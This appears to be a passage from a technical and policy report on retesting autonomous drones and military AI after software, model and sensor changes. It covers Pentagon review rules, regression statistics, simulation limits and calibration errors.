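| Tracking | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Returning | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Landed | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The builder now adds a function for vehicles that disappear behind trees. It introduces a new state, "reacquiring", in which the drone flies to where it predicts the vehicle will come out. The upgrade also lets a drone on its way home turn aside to track a vehicle it happens to detect.

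| From / to | Searching | Tracking | Reacquiring | Returning | Landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracking | 1 | – | new | 1 | 0 |
| Reacquiring | new | new | – | new | 0 |
| Returning | 0 | new | 0 | – | 1 |
| Landed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Testers can examine the new state by itself, for example by checking that the drone finds most of the vehicles it lost and gives up after a reasonable time. The new step from returning to tracking is harder to test in isolation. Before the upgrade, a drone that had started home could only land. Suppose it starts home with enough charge for 30 minutes when the flight takes 20. If each detour to track a vehicle adds four minutes, it can make two and still get home, but with a third it runs out of charge on the way. The new step works correctly every time, and nobody has changed the battery software, but the claim that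 drones always get home with charge to spare is no longer true.

The upgrade also increases the number of possible sequences of ten state changes from 41 to 1,509 for a drone that starts on the ground. Testing each of the five new matrix entries once would leave most of those sequences untried, which is a good reason to test the whole system when the matrix changes.

This rule depends heavily on how engineers list the system's states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. Taken literally, that would include altitude and battery charge, and every flight would produce new states. A builder therefore has to choose a coarser list, and could choose one that treats reacquiring as part of tracking. The matrix would then have one fewer new state and four fewer new entries, although the drone would behave the same.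 A test office can guard against this by agreeing on the list before anyone proposes an upgrade. Learned planners are harder to handle because they may have no explicit states, in which case testers have to infer them from behaviour.

### When a changed weapon needs a new senior review

Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

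Paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the directive requires a modified version of an approved weapon to go through this process again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected adversarial countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Because the paragraph covers only modified weapons, it doesn't apply if an enemy invents a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, although the duty to monitor and re-test still does.

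The directive does not define "substantially". Suppose the armed drone is an approved autonomous weapon, and its builder retrains the detector for snow. If the officials approved it for farmland in all seasons, the update is probably within the approved scope. If they approved it only for dry farmland, its operating environment has changed, and a new review looks necessary. A service that asks for a broad approval will therefore need fewer reviews later. But the updated weapon is compared with the one the officials approved, so a long series of small updates can still add up to a substantial difference.

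The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgement, because it has to submit the weapons that need approval. It can ask a working group of officials whether a particular weapon needs review, but it doesn't have to. Guidance on buying weapons must require the service to document a decision that a weapon is exempt. The directive doesn't require the same for a decision that a change is not substantial. This is surprising, because the service will often have reasons to prefer that answer. Formal development normally begins after a preliminary design review, but a detector that the builder retrains every month has no such review. Two rounds of approval by three senior officials would take up much of each version's useful life.

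Outsiders have little chance to check these judgements. Several months after the directive took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Three kinds of weapons don't need the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming missiles; and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them. Changes to any of these must still go through the testing in Section 3.

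The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. A change in a setting or an operating procedure could make such a weapon subject to review even if its code stays the same. An impact analysis that compares only software files would miss that change. The directive partly addresses this by making combatant commanders, who direct forces in the field, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without approval.

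The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing in Section 3 or the separately required legal review. A law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the waiver's rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, and it can include a classified annex.

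### The 2026 revision

In its March 2026 primer update, the Congressional Research Service listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest version. On June 5, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but by early December the department did not appear to have published a new version.

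A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary to ask what would protect troops and civilians if a hurried revision compressed testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the existing senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository would help with change analysis, because a fault in one weapon could prompt re-tests of others that share a component.

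The revision might also alter what counts as a change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. An update to the software that passes targets from a drone to a gun could then count as modifying a weapon, even if the drone and the gun stayed the same.

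### Manual 5000.101 and the guidebooks

The directive gives little detail about how to plan re-tests. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, gives more. It took effect in December 2024 and also covers unarmed systems, so the patrol drones would come under it if the US military bought them.

Each programme manager has to include in the plan for maintaining the system the criteria that will trigger operational testing after fielding. The test strategy has to identify which measures testers will need to evaluate again when the system gains new sensors or data, or when the threat changes, and include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment. The manual contains no numerical triggers, so two programmes could set very different ones. For the patrol drones, sensible triggers might be any change to the weights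 or the camera, a CUSUM alarm, or a month in which more than a tenth of the flying was outside the tested conditions.

Test plans have to state when and how often the builder trains its models, what regression tests follow, and how any change in performance relates to earlier results. Both the data and the models need version records. Testers also have to consider what happens when a builder compresses a model to fit a different computer, since the compressed model differs slightly from the trained one.

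Testers also have to keep an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, and this matters more with every update. A developer that measures twelve monthly versions on the same images can gradually and unintentionally fit its detector to them, so that the score rises even if the detector is no better in the field. Testers should add to the independent set over time to cover conditions that the original tests left out, such as snow.

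Beyond safety features, the manual requires testers to support the evaluation of any change in how effective and suitable a system is in operation, whether the change comes from a deliberate model update or from drift. They must also support monitoring in the field and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual's largest gap is in the kinds of AI it covers. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a detector trained on labelled images but not a planner that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. The manual nevertheless lists hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, among the problems that test plans must allow for. Section 3 of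 the directive would still apply to the planner if the drone were armed.

The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing give engineers advice, not binding rules. On re-testing, they mainly show why a list of changed files is not enough. Such a list would have missed the new use of the GBU-12 bomb and the ground vehicle that learned on its own to avoid brown surfaces. Testers also can't reliably interpolate between results for a learned component, so even a targeted test needs to sample widely within the conditions it covers.

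### Other legal regimes

UN Regulation No. 156, which many countries apply to road vehicles, makes impact analysis a legal duty. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, they must identify dependencies between the updated system and others, confirm that the update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it, and record whether it affects anything the authorities have approved or any system needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approved property, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The regulation mainly governs the update process and does not limit how many pedestrians a retrained detector may miss. The United States does not apply the regulation and relies more on recalls.

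Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. The provider of a system that keeps learning can avoid repeated assessments by specifying the changes in advance. Under the American directive, by contrast, the test is whether the changed system is still within an approved scope. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not normally cover an armed drone. It might cover a border agency's drone, because its list of high-risk uses includes detecting people in the context of border control.

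Joint Service Publication 936 is the main document for British military AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024 and summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight". The publication makes named senior officers responsible for AI and treats assurance as continuing throughout a system's life. A British team that retrains a detector would therefore have to convince the people accountable for the system that the evidence still holds.

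Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes weapons modified after an earlier review. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers and test engineers answer different questions but may need the same measurements. If a lawyer approved the armed drone partly because its detector rarely confused civilian trucks with military ones, engineers must measure the error rates again after the detector is retrained.

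## Comparing a retrained model with the one it replaces

Engineers usually measure a retrained detector's error rate as an average over a test set. That average can improve even if the detector has become much worse in one of the conditions it has to handle. To find such losses, engineers run the old and new detectors on the same images and compare the results image by image.

### New failures behind a higher average

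Suppose the drone builder tests both detectors on 10,000 labelled images, which cover more conditions than the original daylight flights. A detector gets an image right if it finds every vehicle and person in it and reports nothing that isn't there. The average rises from 92 to 93 percent:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 8,950 | 250 | 9,200 |
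| Old detector wrong | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The new detector corrects 350 of the old one's errors but makes 250 errors that the old one didn't. Suppose 200 of the new errors but only 20 of the corrections are among the 1,000 images taken at dusk. The old detector got 900 dusk images right and the new one gets 720 (900 − 200 + 20), so accuracy at dusk falls from 90 to 72 percent. On the other 9,000 images it rises from 92.2 to 95.3 percent, so overall accuracy still rises. This overall gain is of little use to the agency if smugglers mostly cross at dusk.

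An input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as:

NFR = inputs the old model got right and the new model gets wrong ÷ all inputs tested

In the example, the negative flip rate is 2.5 percent overall and 20 percent at dusk. The positive flip rate, the share of cases in which the new model corrects an error, is 3.5 percent. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) points out that the change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates. A one-point gain on 10,000 cases could therefore come from 100 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 1,100 positive and 1,000 negative.

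Even retraining on the same data causes flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test images, but they gave different answers on 10.4 percent. The researchers estimate that replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2 percent, with no gain in accuracy.

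### McNemar's paired test

The new detector's one-point gain might be a matter of luck in which images the builder happened to choose. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this using only the flips, because images on which both detectors are right or both are wrong don't favour either. With b negative and c positive flips, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here that is 99² ÷ 600, or 16.3. If the two detectors were equally accurate, a value this large would occur about once in 19,000 tests. The builder can be confident that the new detector is more accurate on average for images like these.

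The result would be the same if the 250 negative flips were spread evenly over all conditions, so it can't reveal the problem at dusk. To detect that, the builder has to run the test on the dusk images alone, where 200 negative and 20 positive flips give a value of 146. The builder should choose which conditions to check before seeing the results. If it checks 20 conditions at the usual 5 percent level, on average one will look different by chance even when nothing has changed. The test also counts every flip equally, whether the new detector misses a parked tractor or a person.

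McNemar's test also assumes that the images are independent, which video frames usually are not. Suppose the 10,000 images are really 1,000 short clips of ten nearly identical frames, and all ten frames in a clip flip together. The builder then has 35 positive and 25 negative flips, and the statistic drops to 1.35. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about a quarter of the time. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a way to compare two models on clustered data like this.

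### How many labelled examples are enough

An update doesn't always have to improve accuracy. If the new detector runs faster, for example, the agency may only need to know that it isn't worse by more than a set margin. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and showing it takes more evidence than failing to find harm. In a test with only 20 dusk images, the 18-point fall would typically appear as four negative flips and no positive ones. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, so the fall would not be statistically significant. A builder that releases every update unless it detects significant harm would release this one, and testing less would make its updates more likely to pass.

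Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated two rules for releasing a retrained model, which was tested on 512 examples in each of 32 conditions. In one condition, the model's score had dropped by 0.022, and the limit was 0.02. The first rule, which releases a model unless it detects harm, released this one in 99.7 percent of trials. The second, which requires evidence in every condition that any drop is within the limit, released it in 2.6 percent. The drop was barely over the limit, so it was harder to detect than a larger one would be.

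The number of examples depends mainly on the margin. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that tests each new version of a model automatically. To estimate one model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, it starts from the formula:

n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Estimating a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99 percent reliability takes about 46,000 labelled examples. Measuring the difference between two models takes even more if the system estimates each model's accuracy separately.

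Comparing the two models takes much less labeling when they mostly agree. If they differ on at most 10 percent of inputs, Renggli and colleagues can compare them to within one percentage point using about 22,000 examples, and people need to label only the tenth on which the models differ. That comes to 2,188 labels per version, or about three hours of work at five seconds per label.

The drone builder might accept less certainty. For a paired comparison, an approximate formula is:

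n ≈ 8.6 × d ÷ m²

where d is the share of images that flip in either direction and m is the margin. The factor 8.6 gives a detector that is exactly m worse a 5 percent chance of passing, and a detector as good as the old one a 90 percent chance. With 6 percent of images flipping and a margin of one point, the builder needs about 5,200 images. Halving the margin quadruples the number. At dusk, where 22 percent of images flip, it would need about 19,000 dusk images for the same one-point margin. With the 1,000 it has, it can only work with a margin of a little over four points.

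Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, tested a method that runs both models on incoming data and asks for labels only where they disagree. Over 785 pairs of old and new models, it needed a median of 327 labels for updates that required labelling, compared with 2,906 when people labelled everything. It approved 56 percent of the harmless updates with no labels. This is possible because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree. If the builder compresses a detector and its output changes on 0.4 percent of frames, its accuracy has fallen by at most 0.4 percentage points. But this limit applies only to average accuracy over all frames. If a tenth of the frames were recorded at dusk and all the changes are in those frames, accuracy at dusk could have fallen by four percentage points.

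Strict rules can also block improvements. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit and a three-point margin. It kept the old network in all ten runs, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy, because there were too few images to prove the new one safe. If the border agency keeps its old detector, it will continue to miss vehicles on snow. The agency may do better to release the new detector for snow in daylight and collect more dusk images before allowing its use at dusk.

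### Why a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable as the builder uses it for more releases. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate detector 5 percent of the time, and the builder submits twelve inadequate versions in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent (1 − 0.95^12). In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly over the limit, and at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the test's permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0 percent.

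The problem is worse if developers also fit their detector to the test set, which they can do even if they learn only whether each version passed or failed. Thirty-two versions can produce 2^32 sequences of passes and fails, and Renggli and colleagues make the test set large enough for the accuracy estimates to hold for all of them. Estimating the accuracy of 32 versions to within one percentage point then takes about 157,000 labelled examples, compared with 63,000 if the developers don't learn the results.

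Their system counts how often developers have used a test set and prompts them to supply a new one when they reach the limit. They can then use the old set for training or tuning. Alternatively, developers can replace the test set as soon as one version passes. Until then they have seen only failures, so there is just one possible sequence of results, and 63,000 examples are enough even though the developers see each result.

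For an open-ended series of releases, Balachandran uses fresh data each time and gives each release a smaller share of a fixed error allowance than the one before. If release k's share is proportional to 1/k², the sum of the shares stays finite however many releases follow. Later releases need more labels, but the number grows slowly.

### Training a model to keep old successes

Engineers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. The method that Yan and colleagues introduced, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new model's output differs from the old model's on a training image. The penalty has the form:

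(α + β × [1 if the old model was right, 0 if not]) × difference between the outputs

With α = 1 and β = 5, images that the old model got right count six times as much as the rest. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, this cut the negative flip rate of a retrained network from 6.44 to 2.35 percent but raised its error rate slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. Raising β to 20 gave these images too much weight, increasing the flip rate to 6.94 percent and the error rate to 33.55 percent.

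Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old model and the new one, worked better still, but a drone would then have to run 16 detectors on every frame. *ELODI* (2022) avoids this by training eight networks and then training a single network to imitate their average, so only training takes extra computation. The old model should ideally be trained the same way.

Updates that add categories are harder, because the model can confuse the old categories with the new ones. A detector that learns to recognise motorcycles may start to label some bicycles as motorcycles. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) gives the new categories an artificial advantage during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the old categories more clearly. The network also learns from both the old model and a new one trained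 in the ordinary way.

| Method | Update | Negative flip rate (%) | New model's error rate (%) | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same network retrained | 6.44 → 2.35 | 30.29 → 30.47 | Running the old model during training |
| Averaging 16 networks | Same network retrained | 6.44 → 1.70 | 30.29 → 25.98 | 16 networks in use |
| Imitating an average of 8 | Larger network | 4.30 → 2.11 | 24.66 → 23.10 | Training 8 networks |
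| Margin-preserving training | New categories added | 9.15 → 6.09 | 32.88 → 32.76 | Training one more network |

The first number in each pair is for ordinary training. The rows describe different updates, so they can't be used to rank the methods. On Ricci and colleagues' own harder update, the eight-network method reduced the flip rate only to 7.61 percent. When they switched to a larger network as well, their method had a lower flip rate than the eight-network method (3.79 against 4.27 percent) but a higher error rate (24.95 against 24.36 percent).

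None of these methods eliminates negative flips, and the remaining flips could be concentrated at dusk. Focal distillation is also poorly suited to an update meant to fix errors, because with α = 1 the new detector still learns a little from the old one's mistakes on snow, and with α = 0 the method hardly worked. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes another kind of regression, in which both versions get an image right but only the new one fails after an attacker makes a small change to it.

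### Changes outside the intended scope

The builder retrained the detector for snow, so its output on dry farmland should hardly change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) turns this expectation into a test for language models. Before training, developers declare which inputs the update is supposed to affect. Afterwards, they count how often the old and new models decide differently on all other inputs. This needs no labels because it only compares the two models' decisions with each other.

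When Usama and Qadir trained models on a narrow subject or policy, about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were within the declared scope. In their medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the scope changed by at most 1.3 points, although 7 to 13 percent of out-of-scope decisions switched between right and wrong. They reduced the unwanted changes to between a third and a seventh of their earlier level by also training the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on unlabelled inputs like those it would receive in use. On one of the two main models, this removed part of a small improvement in medical accuracy.

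These were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to a drone's detector. But the builder could easily copy the method by running both detectors on stored footage of dry farmland and counting the frames where their output differs. A high count would not prove that the new detector is worse, but the builder would know which frames to label.

### Testing two versions of the driving software

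A better detector can make the whole vehicle behave worse, so engineers also need to compare complete versions of the software. In differential testing, they run two versions in the same situation and look for differences in behaviour. Because of the oracle problem, however, a difference doesn't by itself show which version is better.

Metamorphic testing lets engineers judge behaviour without knowing the ideal route. They change a situation in a known way and check whether the behaviour changes as it should. For instance, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of a number x can still check that a sine program gives the same answer for x and x + 2π. A rule for the patrol drone might be that slightly dimmer light must not bring it more than 5 metres closer to people. Suppose both versions stay 55 metres from a walker in full daylight. In slightly dimmer light, the old version comes within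 52 metres, which is acceptable, but the new one comes within 31 metres, which is 19 metres closer than the rule allows.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two techniques. Its program searches for situations in which one version breaks such a rule much more badly than the other. It maintains one collection of driving scenarios and another of changes, such as adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. It pairs scenarios with changes, keeps the ones that reveal the largest differences, and modifies those to create the next round. To keep the scenarios realistic, the search starts from recorded driving and penalises scenarios that stray too far from it. The program also produces readable rules that describe when the two versions differ.

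When tested on Interfuser, a learned driving system, in the Carla driving simulator, the program found more distinct, severe differences between versions than simpler search methods did. But because it looks for differences, it will tend to miss a dangerous fault that both versions share.

### Regression tests for world models

Some robots plan with a learned world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 506 pairs of videos. In each pair, one video shows something physically possible and the other something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. A model passes if it rates the possible video as more plausible. The researchers ran each test with four settings, which varied how much of the video the model used at a time, and counted how many of the four the model passed.

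They then kept one model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, unchanged and revised only the test software. Correcting a fault in how the software calculated scores moved accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, but it changed the results of 11 tests. In eight of them, the model went from passing in all four settings to failing in all four, or the reverse. A second revision, which changed how much of the video counted towards each score, raised accuracy to 51.1 percent and changed 214 results, 114 of them for the worse. The number of tests passed fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because more tests ended in a two-two tie and the calculation left ties out.

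Guessing would score about 50 percent on these tests, so this model showed little skill, and many of the changed results may be close to arbitrary. But the experiment shows that a change in the test software can be mistaken for a change in the model. If the drone builder revises its test software between releases, it should retest the old detector with the revised software before comparing it with the new one.

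### Where simulation misleads

Simulation lets engineers run both versions through the same thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. But the results can be badly misleading if the simulator bypasses the sensors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in Carla with 54 driving scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely when the simulator gave it the true positions of everything around it, but only nine when it had to use its learned perception system. Testing a retrained detector in the first way would show no difference from the old one, because neither detector would be running.

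Testers can replay recorded footage through both detectors, but the footage can't respond to what the drone does. If the new detector finds a truck two seconds earlier, the drone would turn earlier and its camera would see a scene that isn't in the recording. Replay can therefore show that the detector's output has changed, but not where the drone would have ended up. Computer-generated images can respond to the drone's movements, but they differ from real ones. If the builder trained the new detector on generated snow but didn't train the old one on it, the new detector may do better in the simulator without doing better over real snow.

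Drones have an additional problem because developers designed many of the standard simulation tools for roads. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that these tools don't adequately represent wind, loss of satellite navigation and other conditions that matter in the air. Results from different runs can also be hard to compare, because the same flight data can have different causes depending on the drone's mode and surroundings. Agrawal and colleagues propose recording the changing surroundings alongside the flight data, but have so far described only an early design.

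The builder can check its simulator by repeating some of the simulated scenarios in real flights, with both the old and the new detector. The most important test is whether the simulator correctly predicts which version does better, and in which conditions. If the simulator shows no difference between them at dusk, but the new detector misses far more vehicles on real dusk flights, the builder shouldn't rely on the simulator to approve updates for use at dusk. Even a simulator that passes this check reproduces only the conditions its designers included, so the builder still needs evidence from hours of real operation.

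## Replacing sensors and onboard computers

When the supplier discontinues the border agency's camera model, the replacement camera sends the detector different images, which can change the results even if the builder keeps the same detector. A new onboard computer can also change the results, even with the old camera. Engineers therefore have to retest the detector with the new hardware.

### How a new sensor changes the model's input

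Suppose the drone's old camera takes images that are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. A truck 5 metres long and 2.5 metres high, seen from the side at 500 metres, covers about 17 by 8 pixels. If the new camera spreads the same number of pixels over 90 degrees, the drone can search more ground at once, but the truck covers only about 10 by 5 pixels, and its area falls from roughly 140 pixels to under 50. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested a detector that finds drones in thermal images. It missed 45 percent of the drones that covered 64 to 256 pixels and about 70 percent of those that covered fewer than 64.

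Cameras also differ in how they record brightness and colour. A 10-bit sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness, while a 24-bit sensor distinguishes about 16.8 million. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, note that the strength of each colour channel can vary by a factor of three or more between sensors and light sources. They changed the colour temperature, exposure and bit depth of test images, and detection accuracy dropped sharply as each moved away from its training value. Their detectors used raw sensor data. Most cameras process their images before output, which reduces these differences but adds others, such as in sharpening.

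Thermal imagers usually compress 12 to 16 bits of measurement into an 8-bit picture, and many reset the brightness scale for every frame. If a truck with a hot engine drives into view, the new scale may make people nearly disappear into the background. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' recordings, the contrast shifted abruptly and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. Many thermal cameras also close a shutter from time to time to recalibrate, which briefly interrupts the images.

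With lidar, the main change is often the number of points on each object. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the rows of points are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and about five rows hit a standing adult. At 0.4 degrees, only two or three do. Radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly. A beam 2 degrees wide spans about 3.5 metres at 100 metres, so two people walking side by side may appear as one object. A new radar may also filter out weak reflections that the old one reported.

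### Training on one sensor and testing on another

Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, a FLIR and a higher-resolution InfraTec. They trained a detector on each camera's images and tested it on both. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) makes a similar comparison between a robotaxi, which has its main lidar on the roof, and a bus with lidars at the front, rear and front corners. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same cameras on an SUV and on a small car, where they are 50 centimetres lower and closer together.

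The table gives each detector's mean average precision on the new sensor. This score rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, and 100 is perfect.

| Change of sensor | Trained on the new sensor | Trained only on the old sensor | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR to InfraTec thermal camera | 69.0 | 45.9 | 61.9 (trained on both) |
| InfraTec to FLIR thermal camera | 62.5 | 61.4 | 69.2 (trained on both) |
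| Robotaxi to bus lidars | 62.0 | 53.1 | 61.8 (retrained on a tenth of the bus data) |
| SUV to small-car cameras, average of six detectors | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 (trained on converted images) |

The experiments score detections differently, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

Switching between the two thermal cameras lowered performance by 23 points in one direction and one point in the other, so a builder can't predict the loss just from how much two cameras differ. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, which may explain part of the gap.

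For the bus, a tenth of the data, at most 1,300 of about 13,000 frames, was enough to recover nearly all of the loss. But the labels had to be good. When Tanaka and colleagues used labels produced by a larger model instead of by people, the score fell slightly, to 52.0. Their best method raised the overall score to 65.6 but lowered the pedestrian score to 62.6, from 65.0 for the robotaxi detector before any adaptation.

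The loss also depends on the detector's design. In the simulated cars, BEVFormer, which takes fixed positions around the car and looks up the matching part of each image, lost 10 points. StreamPETR, which repeatedly adjusts its estimate of where each object is, lost 35. On average, the error in estimated positions grew by 0.34 metres. To adapt the detectors, Embacher and colleagues built a 3D model of each scene from the SUV's images and generated the images that the lower cameras would have recorded. This recovered more than half of the average loss without any recordings from the small car, but it has been shown only in simulation.

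Some sensor changes reduce performance only slightly. In *UniISP* (2026), image processing trained only on images from a Sony camera gave a score of 32.1 on low-light images from a Nikon, 2.1 points below a baseline that used the raw images. Synthetic images alone, however, may not adequately replace real ones. Liiv, Soodla and Bignoumba (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, found that detectors trained only on synthetic thermal images did poorly on real ones, and that adding even a few real images helped substantially. The builder of the patrol drones should probably plan to label about a thousand frames from the new camera, including enough that show people to check that class separately.

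### Calibration within a sensor and between sensors

Calibration within a sensor describes how its measurements relate to directions and distances. For a camera, this includes the focal length and lens distortion, and for a lidar, the angle of each beam. Calibration between sensors describes one sensor's position and orientation relative to another. A drone needs both kinds of calibration to combine a camera detection with a lidar distance, and replacing a sensor can change both.

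Small errors in angle become large errors in position at a distance:

position error = distance × tan(angle error)

If the new camera points 0.5 degrees to one side of where the software expects, an object 100 metres away appears 0.87 metres from its true position (100 × tan 0.5°). Mounting the camera one centimetre too far to the left causes an error of only about one centimetre at any distance. Angles are also harder to set accurately. According to *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025), installers usually position sensors to within millimetres, but rotation errors of one degree or more are common.

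Careful calibration reduces these errors without removing them. Kégl and Benedek (2026), in *FGSCalib*, compared 43 manual calibrations of fixed camera-lidar pairs and found that a single session was typically off by 7.3 centimetres and 0.7 degrees. An error of 0.7 degrees shifts a point 100 metres away by about 1.2 metres. Their automatic method, which matches moving objects between the two sensors and needs no calibration target, came close, with a typical error of 9.5 centimetres and 0.9 degrees.

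Detectors that combine cameras and lidar can tolerate some misalignment. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector kept 96.7 percent of its score after a 0.5-degree rotation of the cameras, or 98.1 percent with an added module that compensates for misalignment. In *UP-Fuse* (2026), one of the comparison models lost 8.3 percent at 5 degrees. These are average scores for road scenes, where most objects are much closer than the trucks a patrol drone looks for, so they may understate the problem for the agency.

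The usual check on calibration is whether the sensors agree, for example whether lidar points from a pole land on the pole in the camera image. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that sensors can agree even when the lidar's own geometry is wrong. If a lidar's beams point slightly lower than its software assumes, the calibration program can compensate by estimating the wrong position and tilt for the whole lidar, so that the points still match the image. When the researchers corrected the beam angles, the lidar's estimated position moved by 5.3 millimetres on average, but its points moved by only about one pixel in the image.

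The correction was also specific to the individual lidar. Lee and colleagues swapped two lidars of the same model between rigs. With their own corrections, the lidars' estimated positions were 2.14 and 1.24 millimetres from the reference. With each other's corrections, the distances were 9.48 and 8.69 millimetres, worse than with no correction (8.70 and 1.85). These distances are tiny, but an error in beam angle shifts measured points further as range increases. The largest average correction among their six lidars was 6.3 milliradians, which is 63 centimetres at 100 metres. The agency should therefore store calibration values by serial number, so that a technician who moves a lidar to another drone moves its values too.

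### Timing errors

A delay also causes a position error, equal to speed multiplied by the length of the delay. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and the new camera adds 50 milliseconds of delay that the software doesn't correct for, the drone moves one metre further before it uses the image. Turning can cause a larger error. At 30 degrees per second, the drone turns 1.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which shifts the estimated position of an object 100 metres away by 2.6 metres.

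The software can correct for a delay if it knows when the camera took each image. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes this capture time from the timestamp attached to the message. If the old camera stamped images at capture and the new one stamps them after processing, every image from the new camera appears newer than it is, and nothing in the log looks wrong. In the paper's tests, delaying the lidar by one frame cut a detection score by up to 88.5 percent, and delaying the camera by three frames cut tracking accuracy by 73 percent.

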